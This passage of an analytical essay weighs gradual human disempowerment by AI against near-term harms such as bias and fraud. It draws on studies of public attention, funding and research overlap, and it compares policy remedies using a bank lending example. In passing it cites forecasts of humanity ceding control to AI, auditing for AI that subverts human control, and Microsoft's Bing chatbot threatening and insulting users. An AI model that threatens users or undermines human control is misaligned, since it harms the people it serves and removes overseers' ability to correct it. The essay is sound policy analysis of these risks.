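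*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* points out that nobody in particular is responsible for a gradual loss of control. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* connects this to the "problem of many hands", in which so many people share responsibility that none of them acts. It argues that knowledge is as scattered as responsibility. One bank knows how many loan officers it has left, but it doesn't know that every other bank has also cut its staff and that nobody could step in if the systems failed.

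A problem can also be neglected because nobody knows what to do about it. Kulveit and colleagues emphasise that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. They suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue and restricting AI's ownership of assets, but expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more a limit reduces profit, the stronger the incentive to evade it. If only some countries adopted the limits, the most powerful economies might be the ones whose people had lost the most influence.

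This is a serious objection to spending billions on the problem now, but a much weaker objection to research, because finding a plan costs far less than carrying one out. Kulveit and colleagues believe people can still intervene, and they list work that could start immediately, such as tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how complex legislation has become. They also want to know how to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence. Without an answer, a regulator could easily restrict the wrong systems.

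Neglect is a reason to fund the first few dozen researchers, but that reason weakens as more people join them. Neglect also doesn't show that the problem is large, since many neglected problems don't deserve more attention.

### The means of correction

The last argument could persuade somebody who cares only about near-term harms:

1. People correct most harms by voting, bargaining, protesting, suing and overseeing officials.
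2. These methods work partly because institutions need people's cooperation.
3. Gradual disempowerment would weaken all of them.
4. Other harms would then last longer and do more damage.
5. People should therefore protect their influence first, so that they can go on correcting everything else.

The Dutch families wrongly accused of benefits fraud eventually got some redress because lawyers, journalists and members of parliament kept asking questions that officials had to answer. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. If AI had run the whole benefits office, perhaps no official could have explained its decisions. Kulveit and colleagues expect that reviewing such decisions would itself require AI, and that laws might become too complex for citizens to follow without it. They also think that a state with AI surveillance could stop protests before they put pressure on it.

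A loss of human influence could multiply other harms without making any single AI system worse. Suppose companies put 100 harmful systems into use each year, and each does $10 million of damage a year until somebody fixes it. If a fix takes two years, about 200 are running at any time and do $2 billion of damage a year. If weaker courts and regulators need six years, about 600 are running and do $6 billion. An incident database would show 100 new systems a year in both cases.

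*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how the process could reinforce itself. Public outrage over minor but vivid issues makes human deliberation look slow and useless, which gives institutions a reason to hand more decisions to AI. People then lose the skills needed to challenge those decisions, and eventually can't take them back. This is plausible, but each step is a conjecture. Several democracies have had decades of outrage over trivial issues and still hold elections that remove governments.

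The best objection is that near-term harms can also damage the means of correction. Deepfakes can mislead voters, and a biased system can shut people out of jobs or benefits. A government could therefore accept the first four steps and still spend all its money on courts, election security and regulators, without mentioning gradual disempowerment. AI might also strengthen some means of correction. A rejected borrower who can't afford a lawyer can ask a chatbot to draft an appeal. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that would argue for people's interests.

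Stronger courts and regulators wouldn't replace the influence people have because their work is needed. A well-funded regulator can order a bank to lend without AI for a week, but the bank can't comply if none of its staff know how. The argument for strengthening these institutions supports giving priority to whatever keeps people able to correct mistakes, and lists of near-term harms include only some of that.

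### People alive now and people not yet born

Of these arguments, only Bostrom's version of the stakes argument depends on distant generations. The others would hold even for a government that cared only about people alive today, as long as humans could lose their influence within those people's lifetimes. Counting future people would make a permanent loss worse and the incentive to prevent it even less adequate, but these other arguments don't depend on counting them.

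Moral views about future people also affect the case for preventing extinction differently from the case for preventing disempowerment. Thorstad notes that, on some moral views, it is neither good nor bad to ensure that future people exist. Someone with such a view would give no weight to Bostrom's 10 quadrillion lives. But under gradual disempowerment people might go on having children, and that person could still care whether those children had any say in how they lived.

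Faster AI progress makes it more likely that people alive now will see humans lose influence, and METR calculates that the pace of progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled by July 2026. Kulveit and colleagues quote the researcher Andrew Critch's estimate of a 40% chance that humanity will gradually cede control between 2030 and 2040 and die out by 2050. That is far more pessimistic than most forecasts, but disempowerment could come much later and still affect people who are adults today.

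Faster progress in AI, however, doesn't speed up disempowerment proportionally. Suppose AI needs 10 more years before it can replace people in most jobs, and institutions then need 30 years to hand over the work. People would lose most of their influence around 2066. If AI progressed twice as fast but institutions didn't, this would happen around 2061. If institutions also moved twice as fast, it would happen around 2046. Roughly half of the people alive today are under 31, and most of them can expect to be alive on all three dates.

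Parliaments probably wouldn't speed up along with AI. A law that takes three years to pass would use up about 8% of the time available in a 40-year decline in human influence and 15% in a 20-year one. Training loan officers under that law would take more time.

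## Whether attention to one kind of risk comes at the other's expense

Many people who work on AI's present harms object that talk of extinction is a distraction. They may mean that hearing about catastrophe makes the public worry less about fraud or bias, that limited money and legislative time go to the wrong problem, or that measures against catastrophe make present harms worse. Each claim needs its own evidence. Nearly all the research concerns extinction or sudden takeover, so it bears only indirectly on gradual disempowerment.

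### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about AI's existential risks makes people less concerned about its immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about existential risks. Others read about immediate risks or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

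The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings. An asterisk marks effects that stayed statistically significant after correction for testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | February 2024 (3,000 people, US) | May 2024 (3,000 people, US and UK) | June 2024 (4,800 people, US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
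| Immediate harm is likely (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would have a big impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The only sign of distraction is the drop of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. It didn't recur in June, when the sample was larger and each person rated every statement instead of one per category. The June result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a large distraction effect is unlikely but a small one is possible. Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

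The experiments are good evidence that people can worry about two risks at once, but weaker evidence about what people would do. A participant can give every harm a 9, while a voter writing one letter to a politician has to pick a subject. Participants also answered after a few headlines, not after months of alarming coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly accepts the results as evidence against distraction in individuals, but considers the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question.

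Warnings of extinction may not capture much attention anyway. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that such warnings haven't produced lasting public engagement, and that concern rises more when people hear about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Several of the researchers work for campaigning organisations, which know a lot about persuasion but also have a stake in the answer. If they are right, gradual disempowerment has an advantage over extinction as a campaign subject, since losing a job is both a present harm and an early step towards disempowerment.

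### News, money and legislation

Extinction risk does not appear to dominate news coverage of AI. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to sort the harms described in news articles into the seven domains of the MIT repository. They covered 12,385 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Among US articles, 37% covered socioeconomic or environmental harm, 31% covered malicious use, and only 20% covered AI system safety and failures, the domain that includes misaligned AI as well as ordinary malfunctions. Human-computer interaction, which includes loss of human agency, was the least covered domain overall, at 9%.

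These figures can't show whether one subject displaced another, because Allaham and colleagues pooled nearly three years of articles. They wouldn't show a dip in coverage of bias in the spring of 2023, when prominent researchers and executives signed statements about extinction. The sample also leaves out most articles behind paywalls.

In *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, posted on the forum LessWrong and elsewhere, Grunewald (2023) compared the periods before and after that spring. Grunewald found that Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" rose afterwards, and that well-known critics of present-day AI gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before. Grants did not fall either. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave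 $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year.

Grunewald also tried to estimate causal effects from the search data. More interest in existential risk was associated with somewhat less interest in copyright and somewhat more in the Algorithmic Justice League, and most other effects were indistinguishable from zero. Grunewald calls this weak evidence because the model leaves out other factors that could have affected the searches.

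The post dates from December 2023, only months after the warnings, and foundations can take longer than that to change their priorities. Grunewald, who works in AI governance, also discloses being closer to the people worried about catastrophe than to their critics. President Biden's executive order on AI, one of the post's main pieces of evidence, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses alongside catastrophic risks, but President Trump has since rescinded it. Grunewald found one case that points the other way, Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where three of the four roundtables about risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk.

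Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, examine the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. Such talk supposedly does this by increasing investment in AI, letting technology executives dominate policy debates, helping companies steer discussion towards the future, and leading politicians to legislate for future systems. For each effect, they ask whether it happened, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. They think ChatGPT's success explains the investment better than talk of existential risk does. On legislation, they point out that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

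That last example is out of date, because California has since adopted SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk. One of the paper's co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. But it is fair to demand a causal link, and critics have mostly not shown one.

The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* is at least one documented case of a narrower focus, since it left out bias, privacy and copyright. A minister who relied on it would learn less about biased hiring tools than from the previous edition. But the new edition also covers jobs and human autonomy, so the narrower focus didn't favor extinction risk alone.

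As with incident counts, a risk's share of attention can shrink while the amount of attention it gets grows. Suppose a parliamentary committee held two hearings on AI in 2022, both about bias, and holds ten in 2026, four about bias and six about catastrophe. Bias has gone from 100% of the hearings to 40%, but from two hearings to four. If warnings of catastrophe got the committee interested in AI, they helped the campaign against bias. If the committee would have held ten hearings on bias without them, the warnings displaced six. Nobody can observe what the committee would have done without the warnings, so counting hearings can't settle whether they helped or hurt that campaign.

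Figures on money have the same problem and are also incomplete. In *AI Ethics Grants*, a post on a grant-finding company's website, Almeida (2026) compares half a billion dollars from ten foundations for responsible AI with $40 million from one call for proposals by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety. This compares a group's total commitment with a single programme. According to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, the AI Now Institute received $500,000 in one recent round to study accountability for AI's effects on labour, climate and government. On the safety side, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists 184 grants in 2025 and 46 so far in 2026 from the largest funder's AI fund. These counts don't show that safety funding has collapsed, because they leave out the size of the grants. An updated version, Manifund's *AI Safety Funder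 Bulletin* (2026), warns that many of its figures are best guesses and that some money may appear twice.

The sources of funding are more informative than the totals. The largest safety funder relies mainly on two donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and supports about a dozen causes. If it stopped funding AI safety, that money would probably go to its other causes, not to the AI Now Institute. Private safety funding may therefore compete more with those causes than with work on biased algorithms. Government research budgets are different, because one agency may have to choose between a project on fairness and a project on loss of control.

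### How far the two research fields overlap

Researchers who study present harms mostly don't work with those who study catastrophe. If they did, a grant to one group would often help the other. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 AI safety papers drawn from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how seriously it engaged with the other field's positions and one for how far it combined the two fields' concerns. A score of 3 or more counted as high.

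| Engagement | Integration | Name of the category | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Disengagement | 95.4% |
| Low | High | Compartmentalised coexistence | 72 papers |
| High | High | Critical bridging | 59 papers |
| High | Low | Radical confrontation | 32 papers |

Three quarters of the ethics papers never mention safety research, and 60% of the safety papers never mention ethics research. Open hostility is rare, but ethics papers are over four times as likely as safety papers to show it (1.5% against 0.3%).

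The 95.4% figure is less bad than it sounds, because it doesn't only count deliberate disengagement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the other side, but their scoring also includes papers whose subject gave no reason to mention the other field, such as a paper on making image classifiers robust to noise. The scores are also less certain than a figure with a decimal place suggests. When the researchers first checked the model's scores against their own, agreement was moderate at best (0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 1 is perfect). It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the later figures aren't an independent check.

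Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found a similar gap by a different method. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 relevant papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 9.5% contained keywords from both fields, and 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. They also emphasise that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two communities, but this is only slightly more than the 53% they found after shuffling the labels at random.

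Neither study shows that one field gained at the other's expense. Roytburg and Miller counted 2,959 papers purely on ethics and 2,874 purely on safety, so neither field has crowded out the other at these conferences.

The separation between AI ethics and AI safety may do more harm to research on gradual disempowerment than to research on either field's usual subjects. Studying gradual disempowerment takes some knowledge of labour, power and institutions, which ethics researchers are more likely to have, and some idea of what much more capable AI could do, which safety researchers study. Of the 163 papers that went beyond a single field, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only six on whether many AI systems that are each safe alone can be dangerous together. The bank's lending system, which works well by itself, raises a similar question.

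### Which remedies help with both

Near-term and long-run AI risks share some causes. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, name two: developers can't reliably make AI systems behave as intended, and competition rewards companies for releasing them too early. Their example of the first is an American health system whose algorithm used past spending to estimate how much care patients needed. The algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs because hospitals had spent less on them. Brauner and Chan helped organise the 2023 statement on extinction, so they had a reason to look for common ground. But *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a Noema article that rejects the focus on extinction, also argues that work on present concerns can reduce longer-term existential risks.

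A shared cause doesn't guarantee a shared remedy. The judgements in the table come from reasoning about how each measure works, not from trials.

| Measure | Operational failures and misuse | Gradual loss of influence | Conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Reveals repeated failures | Helps only if reports also cover trends, such as growing dependence | No |
| Outside audits | Can find bias, weak security and dangerous capabilities | Can test whether an organisation could work without AI | No, apart from cost |
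| Liability | Makes companies pay for losses that victims can prove | Little help, and may encourage automation | Sometimes |
| Limits on releasing model weights | Make it harder to strip out safeguards | Leave users dependent on a few suppliers | Yes |
| Compute controls | Help with the most powerful models, hardly at all with ordinary fraud | May buy time, but give power to whoever runs them | Sometimes |
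| Labour policy | Keeps staff who can catch errors | Preserves skills and bargaining power | Sometimes |
| Competition policy | May improve products or encourage rushed releases | Spreads power, but may speed up automation | Sometimes |

Audits are the most promising measure for addressing both kinds of risk. Brauner and Chan note that auditors have already exposed bias in facial recognition and could look for AI that subverts human control. A bank's auditor could check for unfair loan refusals and, in the same audit, ask who would handle loans if the system went down. But the second check won't happen unless somebody asks for it, and an audit of the AI model alone would not cover it.

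Liability rules can reduce human influence even when they work as intended. Suppose a bank handles 10,000 loan applications a year and owes $1,000 for each wrongful refusal. If its loan officers wrongly refuse 5% of applicants and an AI system wrongly refuses 3%, the bank would owe $500,000 with the officers and $300,000 with the system. A rule meant to protect borrowers would then save the bank a further $200,000 a year if it replaced its officers. Borrowers would get fairer decisions that year, so the trade-off is real. If the system made more mistakes than the officers, the same rule would help protect the officers' jobs.

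The sharpest conflict is over model weights. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can run the model and try to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back. Keeping powerful models inside a few companies therefore makes some misuse harder, but it also makes any bank, newspaper or ministry that relies on AI dependent on those companies, which can raise their prices or withdraw a service. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote a paper that calls open weights "likely essential" to reduce the danger of a company changing its strategy. They found that researchers' most basic disagreement is about how much central control over AI is justified, and that technical answers are still missing.

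Open weights have mixed effects on human influence. A free model lets a small bank avoid depending on a large supplier, but it also makes it cheaper for the bank to do without loan officers.

Brauner and Chan want governments to monitor large uses of computing power so that the public has some say over which systems companies build. That could slow development enough for institutions to adapt. But voice cloning needs so little computing power that this monitoring would miss it, and a government that controlled the supply of chips could favour its allies.

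Labour and competition policy mostly address the loss of influence, but they also affect near-term harms. Rules that keep trained people in important jobs also keep people who can spot errors, but they could leave a task such as stopping fraudulent payments to staff who are slower or less accurate than an AI system. Competition policy can reduce a supplier's power but also make rivals rush. Brauner and Chan give the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted users after a rushed release.

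Safeguards against near-term harms can also conflict with one another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research in which methods for reducing toxic language biased a model against marginalised groups, and a proof that making a system both robust and private is harder than doing either alone. So a conflict between two safeguards isn't evidence that one of them addresses long-term risk.

### Separating the assessment from the politics

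Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, propose separating the assessment of a risk from the politics of discussing it. Someone can think that AI companies benefit from warnings of extinction and still estimate how likely extinction is. Sætra and Danaher would place each risk on a grid by likelihood and impact. They tentatively rate runaway AI as low likelihood and very high impact, and bias as extremely high likelihood and lower impact. They also mention a somewhat longer-term risk, the gradual loss of control over water and electricity systems that come to rely on AI.

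An organisation would then respond to each risk in proportion to its size, by tolerating it, reducing it, transferring it to somebody else, or stopping the activity that causes it. Sætra and Danaher compare this to a chemical company whose executives worry about a spill next month and about whether a business that emits so much carbon can survive. A sensible board would prepare for both risks and treat neither as a distraction.

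Some critics would reject the grid itself, because deciding which risks to put on it is a political choice and including extinction may give it credibility they think it doesn't deserve. Sætra and Danaher acknowledge this, and doubt that people who see a sinister ideology behind the warnings would join in filling out a grid. The proposal is more useful when people disagree about priorities than when they distrust each other's motives.

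The more practical reply is that people with limited budgets still have to choose. The chemical company can afford two plans, but a small regulator may not be able to. Sætra and Danaher concede that attention may be scarce, and that if it is, there could even be a moral case for suppressing some approaches. They think people can discuss how scarce it is like any other disputed fact. Those people might find that there is enough attention for both kinds of risk, or agree to acknowledge extinction risk but tolerate it for now.

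How hard the choice is depends partly on how the regulator organises the work. Suppose it has 600 inspector-days a year for 150 banks. Checking a bank for biased lending takes three days, and checking whether it could lend without AI takes another three, mostly because inspectors gather the same records and repeat the same interviews. Separate inspections would take 900 days, so the regulator would have to skip a third of them. If one team did both checks in a four-day visit, it could cover every bank. Investigating voice-cloning fraud and monitoring data centres require different staff and different evidence, so combining them would not save time in this way, and the regulator would still have to decide which to cut.
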